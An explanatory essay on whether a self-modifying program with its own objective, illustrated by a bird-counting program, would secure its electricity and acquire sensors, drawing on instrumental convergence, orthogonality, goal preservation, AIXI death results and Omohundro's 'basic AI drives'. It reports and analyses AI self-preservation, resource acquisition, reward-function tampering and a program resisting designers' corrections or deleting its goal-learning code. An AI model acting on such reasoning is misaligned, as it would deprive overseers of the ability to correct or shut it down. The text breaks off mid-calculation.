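# Would a self-modifying program with its own objective secure electricity and acquire new sensors?

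## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A self-modifying program can change its own code, including the code that selects its actions. Weak versions are old and common. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) mentions computer viruses that rewrite themselves to evade detection software, and genetic algorithms, which breed and test variants of a program's settings. AI researchers are interested in a more capable, hypothetical program that has an objective, can plan, and can rewrite any part of its code that works badly for that objective. Since the 2000s, researchers have argued about what such a program would do about things outside its objective, such as the electricity it runs on and the cameras, microphones and other sensors that supply its information.

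An example is a program that runs on a rented server and has the objective of counting the birds on a lake accurately. It receives pictures from one camera on the shore and publishes a count each evening. It can edit its own code, and it has an internet connection and a small account that pays for the server. The objective is deliberately dull and involves no fear of death or curiosity. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, similarly imagined an AI whose only basic goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to show how little an artificial agent's goals need resemble a human's. If the bird-counting program protects its electricity, it must do so because the electricity helps it count the birds.

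Whether the bird counter would secure electricity and acquire sensors involves four questions. Would it choose an objective, or only carry out one it was given? Would it recognise that it needs electricity? Would it act to secure the supply? Would it acquire sensors beyond the camera it has? These need separate answers because the answer to one can be yes while the answer to the next is no. A phone that dims its screen at low charge protects its power supply without any representation of why it needs one. A bird counter whose objective is to produce a single count tonight could have a full description of its server, including the wiring, and still have no reason to pay next month's electricity bill.

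### Objectives and goals

An objective is whatever a program's choices serve, whether a designer wrote it, training produced it or the program adopted it. "Wanting" is shorthand for having an objective and doesn't imply human motives, which Bostrom warns against reading into machines. The bird counter "wants" a clean lens if it tends to choose actions that keep the lens clean.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. Suppose a program regularly wipes its lens. Someone who only watches the wiping can't tell which kind of goal a clean lens is. They can test this by breaking the link between the program's wiping and its other goals, for example by having a warden promise to wipe the lens every morning. If a clean lens was an instrumental goal, the program can stop wiping. If it was a final goal and the warden's wiping doesn't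 fully meet the program's standard, the program will keep wiping.

Whether the program would acquire a new sensor depends on this difference between instrumental and final goals. A second camera that covers the reeds would improve the count, so the bird counter has an instrumental reason to get one. A smell detector probably wouldn't improve the count, so only a program with new kinds of perception among its final goals would have a reason to buy one.

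Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these instrumental goals because they raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) had already listed self-protection and resource acquisition among such goals. Bostrom's version allows exceptions for some final goals and some situations. He also cautions that the thesis helps predict what agents would value, but not which specific actions they would take. For example, a bird-counting program with a reason to stay in operation might pay its server rent early or copy itself to a second server.

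### Expected utility and the horizon

Most of the theory behind these claims treats an agent as something that maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, contrasts this modern sense with that of the classical utilitarians, who meant pleasure or happiness. In the modern sense, a program can have a utility function without enjoying anything.

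The expected utility of an action A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, weighted by how probable the action makes each of them:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Suppose the bird counter may take one picture a day, at dawn or at noon. At dawn every bird is on the water, but there is a 30 percent chance of fog. By noon the fog has always cleared, but some of the birds have left. A perfect count scores 1.

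| Action | Fog at dawn (probability 0.3) | Clear at dawn (probability 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph at dawn | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76 |
| Photograph at noon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The program picks dawn. If the forecast raises the chance of fog to 50 percent, the value of dawn falls to 0.60 and the program picks noon. It also picks noon if the forecast stays the same but the noon picture is worth 0.8 instead of 0.7, because noon then wins by 0.80 to 0.76. The ranking of the outcomes is the same as before (a clear dawn, then noon, then a foggy dawn), so the choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between them as well as their order. A program may therefore prefer running to being off and still not act on that preference. Whether it acts depends on how much it stands to gain, how likely the action is to work and what it would have to give up.

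Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four problems for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

A program's horizon is how far into the future it weighs consequences. The horizon can be a fixed cutoff, as with a program that must only count tonight's birds. Theorists often use a gradual horizon instead, set by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give each step a utility u between 0 and 1 and define the value of a whole future as the sum of γ^(t−1) × u over all steps t. If each step is a day, today's utility has a weight of 1, tomorrow's has a weight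 of γ, and the next day's has a weight of γ².

With γ at 0.5, a program gives a count ten days from now about a thousandth of the weight of today's, and all future days combined are worth at most one perfect count. With γ at 0.99, a program gives the count ten days from now 90 percent of the weight of today's, and all future days combined are worth up to 99 perfect counts. Both programs have the objective of counting birds, but the second has far more to lose if its server stops tomorrow.

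### What a self-modifying program can change

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, every action combines something the agent does to the world with a choice of what will govern the agent at the next step. For example, the bird counter might photograph the lake at dawn and choose to run version 2 from tomorrow. The choice can replace the policy, which is the rule that turns the program's history of actions and observations into its next action. Or it can replace the utility function, so that from tomorrow the program counts boats instead of birds. The model assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time.

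Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this sense. A bird-counting program that gets better at telling coots from ducks as it processes more pictures is still following its original rule, which included an instruction to learn. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. They also count cruder cases as self-modification, such as a Mars rover damaging its computer by driving into a rock, because the damage changes how the rover will act.

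After a program has rewritten enough of its code, it becomes unclear what "itself" refers to. Yampolskiy raises this problem for recursive self-improvement, in which a program also gets better at improving itself and may end up with almost none of its original code. Hardware raises a similar problem. The Stanford computer scientist McCarthy (2004) observes in *Notes on Self-Awareness* that the skin marks the edge of the human self fairly well, but in a computer system the boundary may be somewhat arbitrary. Whether buying a second camera counts as self-modification, for example, depends on whether the shore camera is part of the bird counter. The program has the same reason to get the camera either way, so it is simplest to go by the objective, which gives the program reason to maintain whatever code and equipment now serve the bird count.

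### Three meanings of "self-aware"

People who ask whether a self-aware program would protect itself may use "self-aware" to mean that the program has a model of itself, can inspect its own code, or has conscious experience. A program could have one of these without the others.

A self-model is a program's representation of itself as a thing in the world that runs on particular hardware. McCarthy thought self-models would mainly help programs that keep some activity going, such as the bird counter, and were unlikely to help a program that just computes an answer. Two of his formulas concern the energy supply. In one, the machine knows that for every situation s, LowBattery(s) → Aware(LowBattery(s)), which means that it will be aware whenever its battery is low. In the other, the machine knows that this rule fails, perhaps because a sensor is broken, so the battery could run down unnoticed.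 A correct description of its own parts is enough to give such a machine a reason to check its charge some other way or repair the sensor.

Inspecting one's own code is a different ability. A program that checks its own file for corruption at start-up reads its code but represents nothing about servers or sockets. McCarthy points out that programmers can make every component of a machine's state and memory readable to the program, so in principle inspection can go much further than human introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a narrower definition of introspection, under which a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. This definition would exclude a bird-counting program that merely reads its source file, because an engineer with the same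 file could do as well.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models introspect. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted the pattern recorded for a control text. He then added the difference to a model's activity in a new conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time when he added the difference at a well-chosen place and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and leaves aside whether the models have subjective experience.

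He also gives an example showing that a system can have a self-model without inspecting itself. A language model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for such models, because it was trained to say so and not because it examined its own workings. Knowledge from outside is enough for planning. The bird counter could learn from the hosting contract that it needs electricity.

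The program has conscious experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be the program. There is no agreed test for this. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a statistical model that combines confidence in rival theories of consciousness with evidence about a given system. For current language models, its output ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the model is to its assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

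We can answer the questions about electricity and useful sensors without settling that dispute. To recognize that it needs electricity, the bird counter must represent that its counting happens on a certain machine, that the machine stops without current, and that a stopped machine publishes no counts. To recognize that a second camera would be useful, it must represent that the first one misses the reeds. A self-model can include all of these facts. Consciousness becomes relevant only if we suppose that a program might want to see or hear more for the sake of the experience itself. Even then, a designer could make richer perception a final goal and predict the program's choices without settling whether it feels anything.

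### Electricity and power

"Power" can mean the energy supply or influence over people and events, and writing about AI uses both senses. Here, "electricity" always means the energy supply, and "power-seeking" means the pursuit of influence or options. Omohundro (2009) is referring to the energy supply when he lists free energy (energy available to do work) among the basic resources in *AGI-08 Talk*. Bostrom's closing worry about extreme levels of power is about influence.

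Evidence that a program secures electricity is not automatically evidence that it gains influence, or vice versa. For example, a bird-counting program that pays its server bill secures electricity but gains hardly any influence. If it obtained administrator rights over the whole data centre, it would gain influence even if nothing threatened its electricity supply. The two do overlap in practice, because the electricity supply of a program on a rented server depends on a contract, a bank account and the staff of a data centre. An attempt to secure that supply may well turn into an attempt to influence people.

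### The kinds of evidence

Theoretical arguments start from assumptions about an agent, for instance that it maximises expected utility over a long horizon, and derive what it would do. They are the only evidence that applies to programs nobody has built yet. But a valid derivation can't show that a real program fits the assumptions, and changing one number, such as the discount factor γ, may reverse the result.

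Machines that recharge themselves or grow new sensors can show whether a machine is able to detect a falling charge and find a socket in time, or develop a sensor that its builders never specified. They are weak evidence about whether a program would do these things to serve its own objective. If an engineer built a robot to dock at 10 percent charge, its docking doesn't show that a robot built to count birds would come to do the same.

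A language-model agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools that let it act. Experiments with these agents bear more directly on motive, provided the experimenter has not assigned self-protection as the task. The experimenter can add a threat of shutdown or change one line of the instructions, then compare how often the agent interferes. Because the scenario is staged, the agent may be following cues in its instructions or continuing a familiar story about a machine that refuses to be switched off, and a high rate of interference may not carry over to ordinary work.

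Incidents in training and use aren't staged, so a single well-documented case can establish that a behaviour happens when nobody asked for it. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because people rarely write up uneventful runs. The cause can also be hard to identify. An agent that takes extra computing capacity may be protecting its own operation or just trying to finish a job faster, and the logs may not be good enough for investigators to tell which.

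## Whether a program could choose its own objective, and whether it would keep it

To choose an objective, a program has to compare at least two candidates, such as counting birds and counting boats. It needs a standard for this, such as how many people would read each count. But a standard that ranks outcomes and guides choices is itself an objective. If the program chose that standard too, it must have used an earlier one to do so, and so on back to something it did not choose.

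A program can still end up with an objective that nobody wrote for it, because the regress only rules out choosing an objective without any starting point.

### An early argument about goals

In December 1998, contributors to the Extropians mailing list, who discussed how technology might transform humanity, argued over whether an AI could choose its own goals. A contributor who signed as Samael wrote that an AI "will not want anything unless it has been given a goal", unless it picked one up through sloppy programming. Brown (1998) replied that the AI under discussion, a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky, would create its own goals from its growing understanding of the world. Its programmers would have to supply a fair number of initial assumptions, but the program could later discard any that it concluded were false. In a later message, quoted by Clemmensen (1998), Samael wrote, "One must have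 a reason to do something before one does it."

Samael also asked what would stop such a program from deciding that life is pointless and turning itself off. Yudkowsky (1998) answered, "Absolutely nothing." He regarded this as a safety feature, because a program whose reasoning about goals had broken down would probably stop running. Clemmensen pointed out that even if many programs shut themselves down, a single one that decided to extend itself would be enough to produce the same long-run result.

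Brown's answer doesn't avoid the regress. If the bird counter photographs a coot in January, it can discard the assumption that coots leave in winter. But no photograph can show "Count the birds" to be false, because it is an instruction. The program could reject it only by another rule about which instructions are worth following, and that rule would act as an objective.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, went further and claimed that an AI needs no initial goals. In his view, choices follow from a program's knowledge and learned rules of thumb, and separate goal systems are a peculiarity of human minds. He may be right that a program needs no component labelled "goals". But by Armstrong's informal test in *General Purpose Intelligence*, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a program ends up publishing bird counts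 whatever server and camera it starts with, it has a goal by this test, wherever in its code the tendency lies.

By 2000, a contributor to the list's thread *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP* had given up a similar position. The contributor still thought an AI could run without initial goals, but now wanted to give it default ones in case it found no "meaning of life".

### What "chosen" can mean

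Many current AI systems get their tendencies from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a program so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The result may differ from what the designers intended. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes an experiment with a program that earned reward for opening chests in a virtual world. Each chest took one key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased the reward. The experimenters then put the program in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Nobody, including the program, had chosen key-collecting as a goal; the training procedure reinforced it because it went along with opening chests.

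A program could instead pick an objective at random. If the bird counter draws "count boats" from a list of a thousand candidates, it has chosen boats only in the way a lottery chooses a winner. Something must also have caused it to draw at random and determined which candidates were on the list.

Reflecting on existing preferences comes closer to what people usually mean by choosing. The bird counter may notice that its objective doesn't specify whether a dead duck counts, or that counting more often conflicts with counting more accurately. Omohundro expects capable systems to work on such problems, because designers often leave goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, and a program that plans to rewrite itself needs to know what goals the rewrite should serve. He also expects them to remove circular preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago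 to Memphis will drive in circles and use up its resources. A program that sorts out its preferences in this way may work out an objective its designer never thought of, but it still starts from the preferences it already had.

The designer may also write a rule for revising the objective, such as "each spring, count whatever the warden asks for". The program then chooses boats by applying the rule, and its deeper objective, doing what the warden asks, stays the same. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a similar agent, which wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the agent finds a proof, its behaviour may change completely, but its utility function doesn't need to change.

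So a program can adopt an objective in several ordinary senses of "adopt", but in each of them it needs something to start from. Wolfram (2017), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, says that deciding what we ultimately want is the main thing humans do that can't meaningfully be automated. The regress only partly supports this contrast between humans and programs, because it applies to people too. Salib points out that natural selection gave humans goals such as eating well, and that we still value food above genetic fitness after learning where the desire came from.

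### Whether intelligence would lead to particular goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, so a highly intelligent program could use all of its skill to count birds. If the thesis is right, programs that start with different objectives would not necessarily arrive at the same one once they became intelligent enough.

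Armstrong defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals too complex for the agent to store and consult, and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. A program that wants to be stupid, for example, is unlikely to stay intelligent for long.

The simplest argument for the thesis concerns programs that keep their utility function separate from their planning code. An engineer can change the goal in the utility function from birds to boats, and the planner will work as well as before. Many systems lack this separation. For these, Armstrong points to the range of human motives, which includes those of saints and serial killers. He argues that if engineers can build a human-level AI, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had. He adds that a critic who rules out a goal must claim that no training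 process, no course of evolution and no well-funded society working for a million years could produce an efficient agent that pursued it.

Some writers think that reason leads to particular goals. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or contradict itself. He also cites Mark Waser, who thinks an AI with mild starting constraints would move towards certain moral systems. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued over a related idea on the Extropians mailing list in 1998. Bostrom wrote that a sufficiently intelligent being might recognise what is good without being motivated to act on it, so programmers should build in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that they should instead build an AI that looked for correct answers, because any fixed values might contain mistakes that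 grew as the AI developed.

The main question is whether recognising a moral fact can motivate an agent whose objective gives that fact no weight. The bird counter might work out that draining a neighbour's pond to drive more birds onto the lake would be wrong. On Bostrom's view, it could treat this like any other fact and use it only to predict how the warden would react. On Gewirth's view, a program that understood the argument and drained the pond anyway would be contradicting itself. But the program may have no reason to avoid that contradiction if it doesn't interfere with counting birds. This favours orthogonality as a claim about which agents are possible, but it is little evidence of which goals training will tend to produce. Armstrong presents the thesis to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

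### Judging a new objective by the old one

In another exchange, Brown and Yudkowsky (1998) agreed that people could not impose lasting artificial constraints on a complex self-modifying program. That is plausible for a constraint that blocks something the program would otherwise prefer. For example, Omohundro predicts that if designers gave a system a revulsion to changing its own code, the system would get round it, perhaps by building another agent to run the improved code. An objective is different because the program uses it to decide which obstacles are worth getting round.

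Suppose the bird counter finds that it can replace its utility function with one that returns 1 every day, whatever happens at the lake. Its score would then always be perfect. But it has to decide while its objective is still to count birds, so it should judge the change by how many good counts will follow. The rewritten program would have no reason to take photographs, because it would get its 1 without them. The bird counter should therefore reject the change, as it would reject a plan to destroy its camera.

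Everitt and colleagues showed that this reasoning depends on how the program calculates value. They compared three ways of valuing the future from day t, where γ discounts later days and u_t is the utility function in force today:

- Hedonistic value = E_present[Σ γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)]
- Ignorant value = E_present[Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t]
- Realistic value = E_actual[Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t]

Each sum runs over day t and all later days k. E_present is the expected value on the assumption that the program's present policy will keep choosing its actions. E_actual is the expected value when the calculation accounts for the fact that a rewritten program will act differently. The hedonistic calculation values each day using the utility function that the program will have installed by then, while the ignorant and realistic calculations use today's utility function for every day.

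If γ is 0.99 and a program expects 0.76 of a perfect count each day, as with the dawn photographs, its counts from tomorrow onwards are worth 0.76 × 99, or about 75. Suppose that it would publish nothing after the rewrite.

| Calculation | Value of keeping the bird objective | Value of switching to "always 1" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 75 | 99 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 75 | 75 | Either |
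| Realistic | 75 | 0 | Keep |

The ignorant program is indifferent to what it installs because it assumes it will go on photographing the lake regardless, so it might wreck itself by accident. The hedonistic program makes the change on purpose. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. In milder cases it wouldn't care whether anyone switched it off.

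A theorem about realistic programs states that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the program later rewrites itself into will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. To see why, suppose an optimal program considered installing a successor that would act badly after some observation that might occur. Installing it would have a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, so the program wouldn't do it. The same argument applies to each later successor. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily, and still allows harmless changes such as speeding up the program's code.

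The theorem assumes that the program correctly predicts what each modification will do, which real programs often won't. It also covers only changes to the program itself, so a program that keeps its utility function unchanged might still tamper with the inputs that the function scores.

Goal preservation can also be a problem for designers. If they made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic program will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the program learned what people value, the program has a reason to remove the learning mechanism. The bird counter with the spring rule avoids this problem if its objective is to do what the warden asks. But if its objective is to count birds, and separate code will overwrite that objective in spring, it has a reason to delete that code before then.

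### When a change of objective pays

Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored somewhere. One is a utility function that refers to its own stored form. For example, a program whose utility is the length of time its stored function equals zero would do best to overwrite that function with zero. In another, storing the utility function uses a lot of resources, so the program might delete parts it never expects to use. Omohundro considers these two cases unlikely in practice.

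Omohundro's remaining exception involves other agents. Suppose a warden will let the bird counter use a second camera if it promises to delete all pictures of visitors. Once it has the camera, deleting pictures takes effort and adds nothing to the count, so the warden has no reason to believe the promise. The bird counter can solve this by adding a large penalty for keeping such pictures to its utility function and showing the warden the code. It then gets the camera, which makes the change an improvement by its old objective. Omohundro's own example is a program that adds a preference for revenge, even when revenge sets back its other goals, in order to deter attackers.

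Miller and colleagues set out when this exception applies. The program must expect that changing its utility function will serve the old one better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. A program far more powerful than the others would have little reason to change. A program among many equally powerful rivals, all close to failure, might have to give up nearly all of its original goal to stay competitive. They therefore accept orthogonality only in a weak form, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is stable in some environment but not in every one.

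They also show how a series of sensible changes can reverse a program's goal. A program whose goal is to make paperclips allies itself with one whose goal is to make thumbtacks, and to build trust both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to each. They then meet a powerful third program whose goal is to have more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and which threatens war unless they adopt that goal. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first program approved each change by the goal it had at the time, but its goal is now to get rid of paperclips. It could have protected its original goal by making the first change on condition that any later change be approved by that goal. But partners have less reason to trust a program that keeps such a condition. Goal preservation is therefore strongest for a program like the bird counter, which has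 few dealings with other agents that can read its code.

### Whether a program would risk improving itself

Omohundro expects programs to improve themselves, but to study themselves carefully first, because a change of goals would be so damaging. Salib starts from the same worry but concludes that many would decline to improve themselves. People fear highly capable AI because its goals may differ from theirs, and he argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor.

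Copying the objective into the successor may not help. If the objective is "maximise the paperclips that I make", the copy will try to make its own paperclips and compete with the original for steel. Training the successor on the original reward may not work either, because a program can learn a goal that differs from its reward, as the program with the keys illustrates. A program rewarded for making paperclips may have learned the goal of bending metal into their shape. A successor trained on the same reward may discover that casting is more efficient and learn that goal instead. It would then earn more reward but fail at the first program's goal. The first program can't simply copy its bending goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numerical settings that it can't interpret.

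According to Salib, whether a program acts on this danger depends on the order in which programs gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk, and ensuring that a successor shares their goals. He considers all six possible orders and thinks programs will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn to control a successor's goals. He argues that a program has to understand goals and how they can differ before it can improve itself deliberately, and that there are many more ways to build a capable successor than to build one that also has the right goals. He predicts that AI progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs controlled it.

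Salib's argument gives a program a reason to hesitate before retraining, but whether it should retrain depends on expected utility. Suppose retraining would raise the bird counter's daily score from 0.76 to 0.95 if the successor kept the goal, and reduce it to 0 otherwise. Retraining is worthwhile if the chance of keeping the goal is above 0.76 / 0.95, or 80 percent. If the owner will replace the bird counter next month unless its counts improve, it should accept a lower chance because it has less to lose. Salib's conclusion therefore holds only if the risk is large compared with the gain, and he doesn't estimate either.

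Salib's argument also applies mainly to retraining and to building new models. The bird counter could instead rewrite the routine that loads its pictures and check that the new version returns the same pictures in half the time. A coding agent that edits its own tools and keeps only the edits that pass a test does something similar. The Gödel machine uses the strictest check, requiring a proof of benefit before each change. These changes don't alter the part of the program that ranks outcomes, so the argument largely doesn't apply to them.

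Checking has limits, however. The key-collecting program would have passed any test in a world where keys were scarce. Even if each edit has only a one in a thousand chance of altering the goal unnoticed, a thousand independent edits have about a 63 percent chance of altering it at least once. A proof would remove that risk, but the program would have to state its goal precisely enough to prove something about it, which a trained program may not be able to do.

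Salib treats hardware upgrades as a limited and relatively low-risk kind of self-improvement, although he thinks that running much faster might eventually change a program's goals. He is writing about faster processors, but his reasoning applies even more strongly to a backup battery or a second camera, because the bird counter can install either without changing the code that sets its objective.

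## Whether it would recognise its need for electricity and secure the supply

The bird counter can recognise that it needs electricity only if it represents itself as running on a particular machine. A program can predict the world extremely well and still have no way to do this. The clearest example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000.

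### AIXI and its missing hardware

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. At the start, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. After each cycle, it shifts weight towards the environments that fit what it observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted future rewards. No real computer could do the full calculation, so researchers use AIXI to study how an agent would behave with unlimited computing power.

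In this definition the agent is only a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, and nothing inside the environment runs the rule. If AIXI received the pictures of the lake, it could learn that a hut on the shore contains a server, and predict what the pictures would show if somebody unplugged that server. But it couldn't represent the server as the machine that does the predicting. It would treat the unplugging as an event that affects its next observation, much as it would treat fog.

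In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) call this separation of agent and environment standard but unsatisfactory. Their own model also separates the two, which they say makes self-preservation awkward to analyse.

A self-modifying program is better placed than AIXI to recognise its need for electricity. Omohundro describes such a system as having a model of its own code and of the hardware the code runs on. He gave a practical reason in a 2007 talk at Stanford: a program can't write efficient code for itself unless it knows what machine will run the code, although it can learn some details, such as the machine's memory performance, by measuring them.

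A hardware model of this kind may include how long the processor takes to run each instruction but still omit that the processor needs electricity. The bird counter also has to get that fact from its hosting contract and apply it to itself.

### What being switched off is worth

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a way to study death in AIXI without giving it any hardware. In an ordinary forecast, the probabilities of everything that might happen next add up to 1. AIXI's forecasts can add up to less. If the probabilities of all possible observations after some action add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that no observation arrives. AIXI needs an observation before it can act again, so this would be the end of it. For a history h and an action a, the chance of death is

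L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where ν is the agent's model of its environment and the sum runs over every possible pair e of an observation and a reward.

They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this missing probability exactly like a chance of entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. Nobody has to program that 0 in, because a future without observations adds nothing to the total reward. So an agent can avoid death effectively without explicitly representing death, let alone electricity.

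Whether it avoids death depends on how its other rewards compare with 0. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIμ, an agent like AIXI except that it knows its environment from the beginning. If AIμ's rewards are never negative and it has some action worth more than 0, it won't take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If its rewards are always negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. This is unusual, because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what this kind of agent does.

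The bird counter's designer could cause the same reversal by accident. With the discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, its counts from tomorrow onwards are worth about 75, and being off is worth 0. Suppose the designer scores mistakes instead, so that a perfect count earns 0 and a worthless one earns −1. This subtracts 1 from every count's score, so the daily average falls from 0.76 to −0.24 and the counts from tomorrow onwards are worth about −24. If being off still earns 0, the program now does best when its server stops, even though its knowledge of electricity hasn't changed. The designer can restore the original behaviour by also scoring each missing count as −1, which makes being off worth −99.

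Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that a program would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that a program trying to destroy itself would be dangerous in its own way.

Hutter has since questioned the interpretation behind these results. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. The probability is missing because some of the programs AIXI uses to make forecasts stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can exclude all of them in advance. It might therefore just reflect ignorance.

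If its rewards are zero or positive, an agent that assumes the worst about whatever it can't predict would behave as before, because the worst possible future is a run of zeros. If its rewards are negative, the worst possible future is a run of maximum penalties, so the agent would no longer seek out the gaps in its forecasts. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism. The suicidal behaviour therefore depends on a disputed reading of AIXI's mathematics. The lesson for the bird counter's designer holds under either reading, because any program that maximises its total score needs some score for the days when it is off.

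### Learning from having survived

AIXI also has trouble learning how much danger it is in. Suppose a program thinks it equally likely that its electricity supply is perfectly safe and that the supply has a 1 percent chance each day of failing for good. A program still running after 100 days should, by Bayes' rule, lower the probability of the risky supply from 50 percent to 27 percent, and after 300 days to 5 percent. A surviving program would reach these figures even if its supply had been risky all along. About 63 percent of programs with the risky supply would have stopped by day 100 and could not correct their estimates.

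Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path it follows shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk. It may still predict that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

A real program can learn more than this, because most power failures are temporary. When the current comes back, the bird counter finds a gap in its log. It can also look up how often other servers in the district have failed and infer that its own server is about as likely to fail. The same evidence doesn't correct AIXI's drift. For each risky world, AIXI also considers a world that is otherwise the same but in which its own observations never stop. Other servers fail equally often in both worlds, so AIXI can't use their failures to work out which world it is in. The bird counter can use them because its self-model makes the history of other machines relevant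 to its own future.

### Omohundro's argument

A program that knows it needs electricity may still have no reason to secure it. The best-known argument that it would have one is in Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, given in September 2007. Omohundro says that any computation or physical work requires four resources: space, time, matter and free energy. He describes a rational program as a device that converts these resources into expected utility. More resources let a program achieve more of almost any goal, so a program that picks the actions with the highest expected utility will tend to save, protect or add to its resources.

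He derives four "drives" from this, by which he means tendencies that a program will have unless something counteracts them:

- Efficiency is getting more out of the same resources. The bird counter might compress its pictures so that its server uses less electricity.
- Self-preservation is avoiding outcomes in which the program stops running, for example by paying the server rent early.
- Acquisition is getting more resources, including more free energy.
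- Creativity is finding new ways to increase utility, such as a better method of estimating how many birds are behind the reeds.

Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a chess program would have a reason to preserve itself, because "being turned off means that you play no chess". He writes that his nine-year-old nephew can explain the argument to friends, but that some people at his lectures have stood up and screamed at him.

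In the 2007 talk, Omohundro says that agents will follow these drives unless there is "an explicit payoff for them not to". A designer might supply that payoff by giving the bird counter a large penalty for using more than a fixed amount of electricity. Other people can also supply it. In his talk at the Foresight Vision Weekend in 2007, Omohundro argues that even an agent with no morals will behave well if society reliably punishes bad behaviour by more than the agent hopes to gain from it. If tapping the neighbour's cable would save the bird counter 50 but was sure to bring a fine of 100, it should leave the cable alone.

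Omohundro overstates his case when he says that the program's death has the lowest possible utility, so that most agents will do almost anything to avoid it. If the warden would install a fresh copy of the bird counter the next morning, a server failure would lose only one day's count. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) notes that losing any one copy is less of a disaster for programs that spread copies of themselves. Each copy would usually still want to preserve itself because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others', but that is a much weaker reason than avoiding the worst possible outcome.

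His own "Resource Balance Principle" also limits how much a program should spend on electricity. Under this principle, a program has divided its resources well when adding a little more to any use would bring the same gain. The bird counter has bought too many batteries if spending the last 10 euros of that money on lens cleaning instead would have improved its expected count more.

### When a backup supply is worth buying

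Suppose a survey of the lake is worth 1,000 if the bird counter completes it and nothing if the electricity fails before the end. The risk of an outage is 0.1 percent an hour. A backup supply costs 40, in the same units, and cuts the risk to 0.01 percent. For a survey lasting n hours, the backup adds

1,000 × (0.9999ⁿ − 0.999ⁿ)

to the expected value.

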